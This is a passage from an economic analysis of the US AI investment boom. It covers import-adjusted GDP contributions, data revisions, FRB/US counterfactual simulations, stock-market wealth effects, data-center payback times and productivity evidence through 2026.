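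Better trade data would fix the weighting problem, and averaging corrects most of the timing problem. Neither would add the profit that BEA's rules exclude.

Subtracting imports from AI investment can also make comparisons unfair if other kinds of spending still include their imports. Wiseman reports in *US economy expanded at solid 2.1% pace in January-March, government says* (2026) that imports of all kinds took 1.49 percentage points off GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026. Computers accounted for less than a third of that in the Federal Reserve staff's weighted figures. The rest was cars, clothing, medicines and other goods, which economists don't usually deduct from the buyers' contribution to growth.

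Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that AI investment has not overtaken consumer spending as a source of growth. They compare AI investment's contributions net of imports (0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points) with consumer spending's contributions (0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points), from which they do not deduct imports. A fair comparison would treat imports the same way in both.

Equipment and software contributed about 1.3, 0.8 and 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025, with imports included. On the same basis, consumer spending contributed much less in the first quarter, much more in the second and far more in the third. Over the first half of the year, the two contributed almost exactly the same amount, just under 1.1 points each. J.P. Morgan's claim that AI spending was "outpacing the US consumer" was therefore barely defensible for that half-year, and it stopped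 being true in the next quarter. Subtracting imports from both would favor consumer spending, because much of it goes to rent, health care and other services that are mostly produced domestically.

So the Bank of Italy's conclusion about consumers still holds, at least from the spring of 2025 on. AI's share of total growth doesn't have the same problem, because GDP excludes all imports. If AI supplied a fifth of growth after subtracting AI-related imports, the other four-fifths is also net of imports.

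The unadjusted figures are useful for measuring how much AI companies added to demand, though the adjusted figures are still the better measure of US production. In the first half of 2025, AI companies added about 1 percentage point to demand at an annual rate, while the addition to measured US output was around half a point by the Bank of Italy's method and three-quarters of a point by the Federal Reserve staff's.

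Even after the adjustment, the contribution doesn't measure AI investment's effect on GDP growth. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* calls the Federal Reserve staff's calculation mechanical because it leaves out efficiency gains in other industries and the extra spending of people whose shares have risen. The calculation also omits whatever AI investment crowded out.

### Revisions and the latest quarters

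All of these percentages are shares of GDP growth, which BEA repeatedly revises. BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates* lists every quarter from the first quarter of 2021 through the first quarter of 2026 as open to revision. The table shows annualized GDP growth as BEA published it at various dates.

| Quarter | Selected growth figures, oldest first |
|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | −0.6%, 0.1% |
| 2025 Q2 | 3.8%, 4.0% |
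| 2025 Q3 | 4.3%, 4.4% |
| 2025 Q4 | 1.4%, 0.7%, 0.5%, 0.2% |
| 2026 Q1 | 2.0%, 1.6%, 2.1%, 2.5% |
| 2026 Q2 | 1.5%, 2.2% |
| 2026 Q3 | 3.4%, 4.3% |

The newest figures for 2025 raise the growth rate behind Furman's percentage. Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, gives growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, instead of a decline, and 4% in the second. Average growth for the half-year rises from 1.6% to 2.0%. If equipment and software still contributed 1.5 percentage points, their share drops from 92% to a little over 70%. This is an illustration, because BEA may have revised the contribution too. But Furman's figure still matches the official data only if the contribution rose by a similar proportion.

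AI investment's share of GDP growth is most sensitive to revisions when growth is close to zero. Federal Reserve staff estimated that AI investment contributed 0.14 percentage points to growth in the fourth quarter of 2025. That would have been 10% of growth on BEA's first estimate of 1.4%, and 20% after BEA halved that estimate to 0.7%. On the latest figure of 0.2%, the share would be 70%, with no change in AI investment.

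Revisions to both AI investment's contribution and GDP growth changed the share for the first quarter of 2026. Econbrowser used an earlier version of the Federal Reserve staff's estimate, which put the contribution at 0.63 points out of 1.6% growth, or 39%. The later version put it at 0.73 points out of 2.1%, or 35%. Wiseman attributes much of the upgrade in GDP growth to imports, which subtracted 2.59 points in the previous estimate but only 1.49 in the new one. That 1.1-point revision was larger than AI investment's entire contribution. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) then raised first-quarter growth to 2.5%. With that growth rate, a contribution of 0.73 points would be 29%.

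Percentage-point contributions are safer than shares of growth for comparing quarters, because they don't depend on what happened in the rest of the economy. They still change when investment and trade data are revised.

The Federal Reserve staff's series stops in early 2026, when some forecasters expected the boom to fade. Michael Reid of RBC Capital Markets told Wiseman that investment was not on a sustainable path and that data centers would lose momentum, but so far they haven't. In the third quarter, business investment grew at an annualized 12.7%, its fastest rate since 2020, according to the first estimate, which Rainey reported. Investment in software grew at 9.6% and investment in computers at 37.4%.

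Those rates allow a rough estimate of the third-quarter contribution to GDP growth. Computers were about 1.2% of GDP in the second quarter, and 37.4% a year is 8.3% a quarter, so they contributed about 0.4 percentage points. The estimate for software is less certain. In 2025, companies invested roughly three times as much in software as in computers, which suggests a share of roughly 2.4% of GDP and a contribution of about 0.2 points.

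Data-center buildings, which had contributed little until then, may have added another 0.2 percentage points to annualized GDP growth in the third quarter. If the Census Bureau's construction figures rose as steadily between May and October as they appear to have, average spending was about $20 billion higher in the third quarter than in the second, at an annual rate. That increase is only 0.06% of GDP, but it amounts to 0.24 percentage points of annualized growth, before adjusting for higher building costs. This growth would also be more domestic than growth from servers, since the builders work in the United States even when some of their materials are imported.

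The total is roughly 0.8 points before imports. Rainey lists the rapid rise in imports of AI hardware as a drag on growth. If those imports offset three-quarters of the contribution from computers, the same share as in the first quarter of 2026, the net figure would be about half a point. That is around an eighth of the 4.3% growth BEA now reports for the quarter. Consumer spending, which grew at 3.8% in the first estimate and is more than two-thirds of GDP, contributed about 2.5 points before imports.

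The true net contribution is probably somewhat higher than half a point. The growth rates for computers and software come from BEA's first estimate, and Brown lists AI and software investment among the reasons for the later upgrade. Inventories also contributed a great deal to growth, and BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists wholesale trade and manufacturing as the largest sources of their increase. If some of those inventories were imported servers on their way to data centers, the rough estimate subtracts them as imports but does not yet count them as investment.

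Any estimate of AI investment's share of third-quarter growth will change again as BEA collects more data. Between October and November, BEA raised its estimate of growth for the quarter by 0.9 percentage points, which is more than AI investment appears to have contributed even before subtracting imports.

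## Simulations of the economy without the build-out

An electrician who wires a data center adds to GDP. If nobody had built the data center, the same electrician might have wired a hospital, which would also have added to GDP. The contribution formula includes the data center in full without subtracting the work that might have been done instead, so it doesn't show how much smaller the economy would have been without AI. Measuring that difference requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

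The gap between AI's contribution to growth and its true effect depends on how busy the economy is. In a deep recession, the electrician might have had no other work, and the gap would be small. In 2026 the United States was at roughly full employment, so most of the workers had other jobs to go to, and the loans and electricity had other uses too. Without the build-out, the Federal Reserve (the Fed) would also have had less reason to keep interest rates high, so families and firms would have borrowed and built more. Economists call the loss of such projects crowding out.

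### Furman's simulation

In 2025, Furman guessed that without the build-out, faster growth elsewhere would have made up for about half of AI's contribution. He replaced the guess in November 2026 with a simulation in FRB/US, a model of the US economy that Fed staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. Its 284 equations cover households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, and about 60 of them were estimated from decades of data. To run a counterfactual, an economist solves the equations twice, once with some change to the economy and once without it, and compares the results.

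The simulated change is spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment above its 2015–2022 trend. It begins in mid-2024 and reaches 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

Furman assumes that 75% of this extra spending goes to imports. The share is close to 90% for computers and 80% for communications equipment, but only about 10% for construction. What remains is demand for American production:

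1.3% of GDP × 25% ≈ 0.33% of GDP

Besides this direct effect, the model includes two indirect effects that work in opposite directions. Builders and suppliers spend part of their extra income, which raises demand further. The Fed gradually adjusts its interest rate by a rule that responds to inflation and the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustain. Extra demand raises output relative to that limit, so rates rise, and housing and other investment that depends on borrowing falls.

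| Scenario | Date | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-out so far | Third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 |
| Build-out and stock-market boom so far | Third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 |
| Spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, no stock-market effect | End of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 |
| Spending keeps rising by 0.5% of GDP a year, no stock-market effect | End of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 |

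For the build-out alone, the simulated effects are all close to the direct effects given by the multiplication. Spending of 1.6% of GDP has a direct effect of 0.4% and a simulated effect of 0.45%. If spending climbs to about 2.6% of GDP by the end of 2028, the direct effect is 0.65% and the simulated effect is 0.7%. The extra rounds of spending and the higher interest rates seem to nearly cancel out, so imports explain almost all of the difference between a 1.3% boom and a 0.3% effect. Crowding out occurs in the simulation, but its effect is much smaller than the 2025 guess suggested.

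These are changes in the level of GDP, not in its yearly growth. The build-out raised GDP by 0.3% over more than two years, which added an average of about 0.13 percentage points a year to growth, or about 0.27 points with the stock market included. If spending levels off, the effect rises from 0.3% to 0.45% by the end of 2028, adding less than 0.1 points a year to growth. The Federal Reserve staff's accounting, which excludes software, gave a net contribution of 0.21 points in 2025. That is not far from Furman's average, which is reassuring because the two methods share little apart from the spending data.

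### The stock market

Half of Furman's 0.6% comes from rising share prices, which increase spending through the wealth effect. People whose retirement accounts have grown tend to save less of their income and can borrow more easily, so they spend more. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

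In the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Josh Bivens, the think tank's chief economist, uses the standard estimate that a one-dollar change in stock wealth changes consumer spending by about two cents. A $1 trillion rise in stock wealth would therefore raise spending by about $20 billion a year. Like AI capex, this extra spending adds to growth only while it is rising.

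The rule gives a rough check on the simulation. An extra 0.3% of GDP is about $100 billion. If consumers spend two cents of each dollar of new stock wealth, that would require only $5 trillion of new wealth. Byron Gangnes, an economist at the University of Hawaii, estimates much more extra consumer spending since late 2022, between $255 billion and $509 billion, according to UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026). Furman's figure may be lower partly because it measures the effect on GDP, after subtracting what consumers spend on foreign goods and the other spending that higher interest rates discourage.

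Estimates of the wealth effect for 2025 alone are further apart. In a Banque de France paper, *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, Bigot and Espic (2026) attribute around half of that year's 2.1% growth in US consumption to rising household wealth. Consumption is nearly 70% of GDP, so this equals about 0.7 percentage points of GDP growth. France's statistics institute, INSEE (2026), estimates the effect at 0.1 points.

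Bivens's rule gives an answer between the two. By his count, US households owned about $40 trillion of stock. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose by about 16% in 2025, which implies a gain of roughly $5.5 trillion for households. At two cents per dollar, that comes to $110 billion, or about 0.35% of GDP. This overstates AI's contribution, since other companies' shares rose too.

Bigot and Espic's figure probably overstates AI's effect. They count household wealth in general, and they estimate its influence by fitting an equation to quarterly data from 1990 to 2019. The equation relates consumption to income, government transfers, credit, unemployment and the S&P 500, and it also pulls consumption back toward a long-run relationship with income and wealth. It is hard to separate the effects of wealth and optimism with such an equation. When people expect good times, they buy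 shares and spend more, even if the rise in share prices causes none of the spending. But Bigot and Espic also find that the wealth effect has grown since the early 1990s, as do Mitra and Rapach (2026) in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, so a rule from older data may now be too low.

### Simpler counterfactuals

Economists can also estimate, without a model, how large GDP would have been if AI-related spending had stayed on its old trend. Panday and Gruenwald, of S&P Global, did this for the second quarter of 2025, using the trend from 2011 to 2022, and concluded that GDP was about half a percentage point larger than it would otherwise have been.

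That is more than Furman gets from the build-out alone five quarters later, when AI spending was far higher. Much of the difference comes from how they define AI spending. Panday and Gruenwald include software, research and development and power construction, which Americans mostly supply, while Furman's categories consist mainly of imported hardware. Extending a trend also leaves out interest rates and competition for workers, so nothing in the calculation offsets the extra spending.

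Bivens applies the same categories to growth instead of the level of GDP. These categories added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to growth from 2007 to 2019 and 0.76 in the first half of 2025, so he treats the difference of about 0.35 points as AI's contribution. That figure is before subtracting imports, which he thinks could easily be a third or more of the equipment. Comparing averages avoids projecting a trend far into the future, but half a year is a very short period for such a volatile series.

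Gangnes estimates that without AI investment and the wealth effect from the stock market, US growth over the past year would have been weaker by between half a percentage point and just over one point. Even the low end is large next to Furman's 0.6%, which accumulated over more than two years. Gangnes includes software, which explains some of the gap, and his larger wealth effect probably explains much of the rest. In the Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, Bivens similarly puts the combined effect at over a percentage point of growth.

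None of these estimates implies that AI alone was keeping the country out of recession. According to BEA's latest figures, growth averaged about 2.3% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, so subtracting a full point still leaves a growing economy. Gangnes reaches the same conclusion. In his slides, *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, Bivens expected "detectable upward pressure on unemployment rates" without AI spending, but not necessarily a recession.

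### Testing the assumptions

Furman calls FRB/US "just one model, not the definitive truth," and he lets visitors to his website change the settings. The results depend most on the share of spending that goes to imports. The direct effect is 0.33% of GDP if that share is 75%, 0.13% if it is 90%, and 0.52% if it is 60%. Furman thinks the trade data point to a share above 75%, which would make the effect smaller. But measured GDP omits Nvidia's return on American design work, so the build-out's effect on actual production is somewhat larger.

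The choice of trend has a limited effect on the estimate. Furman's trend accounts for roughly 1.2% of GDP. If the trend were a quarter lower, perhaps because unusually large computer purchases during the pandemic had inflated it, the boom would be 1.6% of GDP and its direct effect 0.4%. Even on the wholly unrealistic assumption that companies would have bought none of this equipment without AI, the direct effect would be only about 0.6%.

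It is harder to know what the Fed would have done. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, regards AI-driven demand as his main inflation concern and says that a sustained rise would need a policy response, according to MacroMicro, an economic data service. That fits the rule in the simulation. Kevin Warsh, President Trump's nominee in early 2026 to lead the Fed, argued instead that AI would raise productivity enough for the economy to grow fast without inflation, which would justify lower rates, according to Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026). If the Fed acts on that view, crowding out will be weaker and the build-out will raise GDP by more than Furman estimates, at least until inflation forces rates up.

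People in the simulation form their expectations from past patterns in the data, so nobody expects to be richer in 2030 because of what AI can do. If people did expect that, they might spend some of that future income now, which would make the boom larger. But investors would also anticipate the Fed's response and push up long-term interest rates sooner. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

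Another weakness of the simulations is that FRB/US, as a model of the whole economy, has no separate markets for electricians or memory chips. Carollo and colleagues find that prices have risen for memory chips and other direct inputs to data centers. A shortage of electricians delays a hospital's construction whatever the interest rate is, so FRB/US may understate crowding out in construction.

Furman also assumes that the new equipment does not raise productivity, so in his simulation a data center adds to the economy only while it is being built. This is reasonable for 2026, since Carollo and colleagues judge that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far, but it becomes less reasonable with each year of the projection to 2028. It also limits what can be inferred from the 0.3% about long-run growth. The simulation measures only the demand that the spending creates, so the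 result could be the same whether the economy is approaching a singularity or wasting its money on servers.

### What a bust would cost

The FRB/US model is nearly symmetric, so Furman's estimated effects of the boom ending are roughly those of the boom in reverse, but they occur faster. He estimates that if AI spending fell back and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. He describes this as "nothing resembling a recession."

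In an AI bust, the drop in investment should have a fairly mild effect on the United States because foreign producers would lose most of the orders. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Neil Shearing of Capital Economics expects Taiwan and Korea to be hurt more. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) suggests that lower imports could nearly offset lower investment.

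Most of the danger to the US economy comes from the stock market. Furman isn't sure that AI is a bubble. If it is, his base case is a 25% fall in the S&P 500, his more pessimistic case is 35%, and his very unlikely worst case is 50%, according to the Chinese business news site 每经网 (*前白宫经济顾问警告：若AI泡沫破裂，标普500或下跌25%*, 2026). Mitra and Rapach examine the same three falls and project declines in consumption that are large by historical standards.

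The table uses Bivens's figures to estimate roughly how much a fall in stock prices would reduce consumer spending. It applies each fall to $40 trillion of household stock holdings. For each dollar lost, spending drops by two cents using Bivens's figure, or by 2.7 cents using the figure Econbrowser takes from Bigot and Espic's work. GDP is $34 trillion.

| Fall in share prices | Lost wealth | Lost spending at 2 cents | Lost spending at 2.7 cents |
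|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $10 trillion | $200 billion (0.6% of GDP) | $270 billion (0.8%) |
| 35% | $14 trillion | $280 billion (0.8%) | $378 billion (1.1%) |
| 50% | $20 trillion | $400 billion (1.2%) | $540 billion (1.6%) |

The losses so far have been much smaller. The S&P 500 was about 5% below its recent high in mid-November 2026, according to Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026). By the same arithmetic, a decline of that size would reduce GDP by at most 0.2%.

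Bivens calculates that a $10 trillion loss of stock wealth would reduce spending by 0.65% of the slightly smaller GDP of the time. He thinks a healthy economy could probably absorb such a loss without a recession, even within a single year. Relative to the economy, the $10 trillion is about half the wealth that households lost when the housing bubble burst in 2006–2009, and a dollar of lost housing wealth reduces spending at least twice as much as a dollar of lost stock wealth.

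More pessimistic forecasters seem to assume a stronger reaction from consumers. The Economist calculates that a stock-market fall like the dot-com bust would reduce household net worth by 8% and spending by 1.6% of GDP, enough for a recession (The Nightly's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark*). US households' net worth is around $175 trillion, so this implies that they would cut spending by about 3.5 cents for each dollar of wealth lost. A November 2025 Wall Street Journal article, summarized by UDLAP, a Mexican university, says a 20 to 30% fall in the market would reduce growth by up to 1.5 points. If all of that came through consumers, they would have to cut spending by nearly four cents per dollar lost. The article adds 0.5 to 1 point for a slowdown in AI investment, which looks too high given how much of the equipment is imported.

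Two cents may still be too low an estimate for a crash. A disorderly fall would also make households and firms uncertain, and Econbrowser notes that uncertainty itself reduces demand. Lenders could deepen the fall if AI companies had borrowed heavily. Bivens saw little sign of that when he wrote his overview, because firms were paying for most of their investment out of profits. That evidence is already dated, because the largest spenders' capex is now growing faster than their cash flow. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the new leases and joint ventures raise debt on individual data centers and hide obligations that come due only if something goes wrong. They also leave many investors dependent on the same few tenants. FRB/US has no equation for a chain of defaults among data-center owners, so Furman's half a point is better read as the loss from an orderly decline.

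A crash wouldn't show that AI is useless, either. Jared Bernstein, who, like Furman, once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Krugman (2026) in *bubbel trubbel* that AI was probably a bubble and also likely to raise productivity significantly. Bivens similarly argues that competition could drive down profits even if the technology works as well as its makers hope.

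## Output, revenue and productivity data

Furman's simulation leaves out the computing time that data centers produce once they open. Their owners rent it out or use it to run AI services such as chatbots. Sales of computing time or these services to final buyers add to GDP directly.

Sales to other businesses take longer to raise GDP. Suppose a carmaker starts paying $1 million a year for AI design tools but sells the same cars at the same prices. The AI company's value added rises by about $1 million and the carmaker's falls by $1 million, so GDP doesn't change. GDP rises only if the carmaker produces more or better cars, or if the designers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. Those gains would appear in productivity statistics, while direct sales should appear sooner, in industry and revenue data.

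### What technology industries added

Carpinelli and colleagues find that three technology industries, measured by value added, together contributed 0.48 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.69 in the second. These contributions made up nearly 40% of growth in the first half of the year as BEA then measured it, but would make up a little under 30% using BEA's latest growth figures.

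Companies that design and run computer systems for other businesses contributed 0.38 of the 0.69 points in the second quarter, and makers of computers and electronics contributed 0.17. The group that includes data processing, where data centers are classified, contributed only 0.14.

These totals are higher than the 0.3 and 0.6 points that the same economists calculate from spending net of imports. The spending figures cover only new investment, while value added also includes what companies earn from equipment and software they already own. For example, a cloud company's rental income from a server bought in 2023 counts toward value added but not toward the spending figures.

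The gap is weak evidence that AI services were already raising GDP, because it is only 0.1 to 0.2 points and the three industries do much work unrelated to AI. They also sell much of their output to other businesses. If a bank closes its computer department and hires an outside firm, value added moves from banking to technology, and the technology industries' contribution rises even if total output doesn't.

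### Can a data center repay its cost in a year?

Carpinelli and colleagues expect AI services to add about as much to GDP before long as AI investment has. They base this partly on how quickly a data center earns back its cost. They calculate this for a single server rack, a cabinet holding 72 of Nvidia's AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. The rack costs about $3 million, and its share of the land, building, electrical systems, cooling and other items brings the total to $4.5 million.

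In October 2025, the list price for renting an equivalent rack was $756 an hour at CoreWeave, $762 at Amazon and $1,152 at Oracle. A full year's rental at those prices comes to between $6.6 million and $10.1 million, while electricity, maintenance and other running costs are about $190,000 a year.

payback time = cost ÷ (yearly rent − yearly running costs)

At CoreWeave's price, the payback time is $4.5 million ÷ ($6.62 million − $0.19 million), or about eight months. At Oracle's price, it is five and a half months. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate roughly a year because the calculation leaves out idle hours, failed chips, discounts, and the staff and software a cloud company needs to rent out its machines. It also leaves out extra charges for storage and networking, which would shorten the payback.

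The result depends heavily on two of those omissions, the share of hours rented and the average discount. This table varies both, starting from CoreWeave's list price.

| Hours rented | Discount | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 8 months |
| 80% | 20% | 13 months |
| 80% | 50% | 22 months |
| 60% | 60% | 39 months |

The one-year estimate holds if idle time and discounts together cost the owner less than about 29% of the list rent. Idle time probably isn't a serious problem yet. Carpinelli and colleagues cite Goldman Sachs research that found high utilization and a shortage of capacity in 2025, and in 2026 Carollo and colleagues still described demand for some data-center inputs as exceeding production. Discounts are a bigger concern because large customers negotiate long contracts, often at unpublished prices, so list prices may be a poor guide to what the average rack earns.

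Cloud revenue suggests that the true payback period is longer than a year. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in around $350 billion over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025, and Carpinelli and colleagues put the growth of that revenue at well above 20%. If it grew by 25%, it rose by $70 billion in a year. The five companies in Wachter and Wachter's total spent $226 billion on capex in 2024. Even if only half of that went into new capacity that these three clouds could rent out, a one-year payback would have required at least $113 billion of extra revenue.

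The comparison is rough, and the assumption of one half is a guess. Some of the 2024 spending paid for buildings that hadn't opened, and companies keep many servers for their own products, such as search and advertising. But some of the $70 billion must come from ordinary cloud services such as web hosting, which probably still bring in most of the revenue. A payback of about two years would fit these figures better than one of eight months, though it would still be quick for an investment this large.

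AI revenue has kept growing in 2026. Carollo and colleagues report that companies that produce AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. Gross output is total sales, with no deduction for inputs, so it includes the money that OpenAI collects from subscribers and then pays a cloud company for computing. Adding AI companies' sales to cloud revenue would count that money twice.

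If the three clouds maintained 25% growth, they took in nearly $440 billion over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, about $90 billion more than a year earlier. Their revenue would have to more than double in a year to add as much as the five companies spent on capex in 2025 ($381 billion). Some of the return on that spending may come from Meta's advertising and other products outside the clouds, but company accounts don't show how much of that income depends on AI.

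### Who buys the output

Full data-center racks raise GDP quickly only if much of the computing goes to final users. Carpinelli and colleagues assume it does, because few companies outside the AI industry were using AI heavily at the time of writing. They know of no data on how much of the computing goes to final users.

Exports are the easiest final sales to check, and so far they are small. US exports of computer services, which include cloud computing, reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That was 11% more than a year earlier, an increase of about $8 billion, or less than 0.03% of GDP. Total cloud revenue was growing at least twice as fast.

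Research by AI companies is probably a larger source of demand. Training runs count as final use even though no customer outside the industry has bought anything. Cloud companies also supply some of the money. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, while Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. The rent these customers pay adds to GDP under the rules, but it is poor evidence of demand for the output in the rest of the economy.

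The assumption about final users also becomes less accurate as ordinary companies adopt AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that adoption was already widespread but shallow. The more computing these firms buy, the more its effect on GDP depends on whether it makes them more productive.

### Productivity since 2023

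Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, grew at an annualized rate of 3.6% in US business outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The figure will probably be revised up, because it predates BEA's upward revision of GDP growth for the quarter.

One quarter's productivity growth figure is a poor guide to the trend. Quartz (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3%. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.4%, but by November the estimate was 2.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026).

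Productivity growth over four quarters is steadier, and it has not picked up during the build-out. *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025* (Ferreira, 2026) reports growth of 2.5% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. Growth was 2.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the figure for the year to the third quarter. BEA's revision might add two or three tenths of a percentage point to that figure.

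The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) provides averages over longer periods, along with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain.

| Period | Labor productivity, growth per year | TFP, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
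| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Recent growth is clearly faster than in 2007–2019, but growth in 2025 was below the 2000–2007 average. It was also slower than in 2024, mainly because TFP growth fell by almost half.

Capital added 0.9 percentage points to labor productivity growth in 2025, down from 1.1 in 2024. The fall is surprising because workers produce more per hour when they have more equipment, so an investment boom should raise capital's contribution. However, the 2025 estimate is preliminary and uses only six broad types of asset, compared with 90 in the finished version, so it groups servers with delivery trucks. Servers lose value quickly, so a dollar of servers has to earn more each year than a dollar of trucks, and the detailed method gives servers more weight to reflect this. The finished estimate may therefore show a larger contribution from capital and, since TFP is what remains,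 a smaller one from TFP.

Productivity growth was already rising before AI could have had much effect. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the start of 2023 and puts growth at 2.7% a year from then until the third quarter of 2025. ChatGPT had been released only weeks earlier, and the five large technology companies' capex fell slightly in 2023. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI, and that AI's effect has been small so far. The national figures can't rule out that AI helped keep growth up after those other factors faded.

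Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson saw a turning point in productivity in early 2026. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his estimate that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7%, implying that output per worker had grown faster than the earlier job count suggested. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, likewise concluded in March 2026 that revised national data were showing gains from AI.

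Later data weakened the case for a takeoff. BEA now puts GDP growth in that fourth quarter at 0.2%, and Ferreira puts productivity growth for 2025 at 2.1%, which is good by recent standards but lower than in 2024.

### More and less exposed industries

If AI is raising productivity, the effect should appear first in industries whose work it can do. Soto and colleagues sort industries into three groups by exposure to AI. The high group contains information, finance, and professional and business services, while the low group includes construction, utilities and hotels. Productivity has grown faster in the high group, but it also did before generative AI, and the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly steady.

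Output per worker rose by 13.7% in the information sector and 2.2% in the whole economy in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The averages since 2010 are 7.7% and 1.2%, so the gap in growth rates widened from about 6.5 percentage points to 11.5.

That may well be an effect of AI, but it could come from producing AI rather than using it. The information sector includes data centers, which need few workers. When a company fills a new building with servers and rents them out, the sector's output per worker jumps even if nobody in it works faster. Job cuts also make the cause harder to identify. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted by Ma, thinks technology companies first cut jobs because they had hired too many people during the pandemic. But he credits AI with a large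 contribution to productivity because the cuts continued while output boomed.

Even a genuine acceleration in the sector's productivity would have a limited effect on national growth. If the sector produces about 5% of GDP, an extra 6 percentage points of productivity growth there adds around 0.3 points to growth in the whole economy. For AI to add much more than that, productivity also has to grow faster in the industries that buy it.

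### Are the gains late or small?

Carollo and colleagues expect AI to eventually bring large and lasting productivity gains. They regard it as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Soto and colleagues note that measured gains from earlier technologies of this kind came years after the investment.

Brynjolfsson and others explain the delay with the "productivity J-curve." Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes five of them off their normal work to reorganize the business around AI. Output falls by 5% while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls. The five are building something valuable, but the accounts mostly don't record it as investment. Later the five return to normal work, and the new methods raise output to 10% above its original level. Measured productivity is then about 16% above its low point, which overstates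 the true gain after the earlier figures understated it.

The J-curve argument is reasonable, but without a time limit it can be used to explain away any disappointing number. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in February 2026 that AI might or might not follow a J-curve. He found no sign of AI in national data on jobs, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

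Brynjolfsson claimed that the economy was moving from investment into a "harvest phase," yet he also found that many businesses use AI only minimally, while a small group of heavy users automates whole processes. Baslandze and colleagues also found shallow adoption. Most firms can't be seeing the results of a reorganization they have barely begun. Shallow use is a good reason to expect more gains later, but also a reason to doubt that AI explains much of the growth since 2023.

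The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu has argued that the gains from AI may be modest. Wells quotes his 2024 conclusion that, given the tasks AI models were meant to perform, "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains." The list of tasks has grown since. Soto and colleagues cite measurements by METR, a group that tests AI models, in which the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles every several months. This makes Acemoglu's conclusion less convincing for the models of 2026, though his method still starts from the right question, which is how much of the economy's work AI can do cheaply.

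Weak national productivity growth could mean that AI's gains are delayed or that they are small or absent, so firms that already use AI heavily are more informative. If the gains are delayed, these firms should pull ahead first. If their measured output per hour stays close to that of similar firms for several years after they reorganize, the lag argument is much weaker. Executives' opinions can't settle the question, because Baslandze and colleagues find that measured gains are smaller than executives perceive. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors.

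Industry data could also count against the lag argument. Soto and colleagues would treat a widening productivity gap between high- and low-exposure industries as a sign of broader change. If intensive AI use spreads through finance and professional services but the gap stays the same, the lag argument becomes less plausible. Some of the gain could be missing from the data, however, because statisticians often infer service output from revenue. A law firm that uses AI to do the same work for half the price may appear to produce less, unless the price index reflects the lower price.

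Industries also differ for reasons unrelated to AI, so a better test would compare the same industry in different places. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, a BEA paper, matches AI use in each state and industry in 2025–2026 with economic performance from 2016 to 2024, and removes nationwide trends in each industry. Because most of the performance data predates the AI use, a positive link could simply mean that stronger businesses adopted AI. The same comparison using output from 2026 onward would be more informative, especially if heavy users had been no more productive than their peers beforehand.

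## Price and depreciation data
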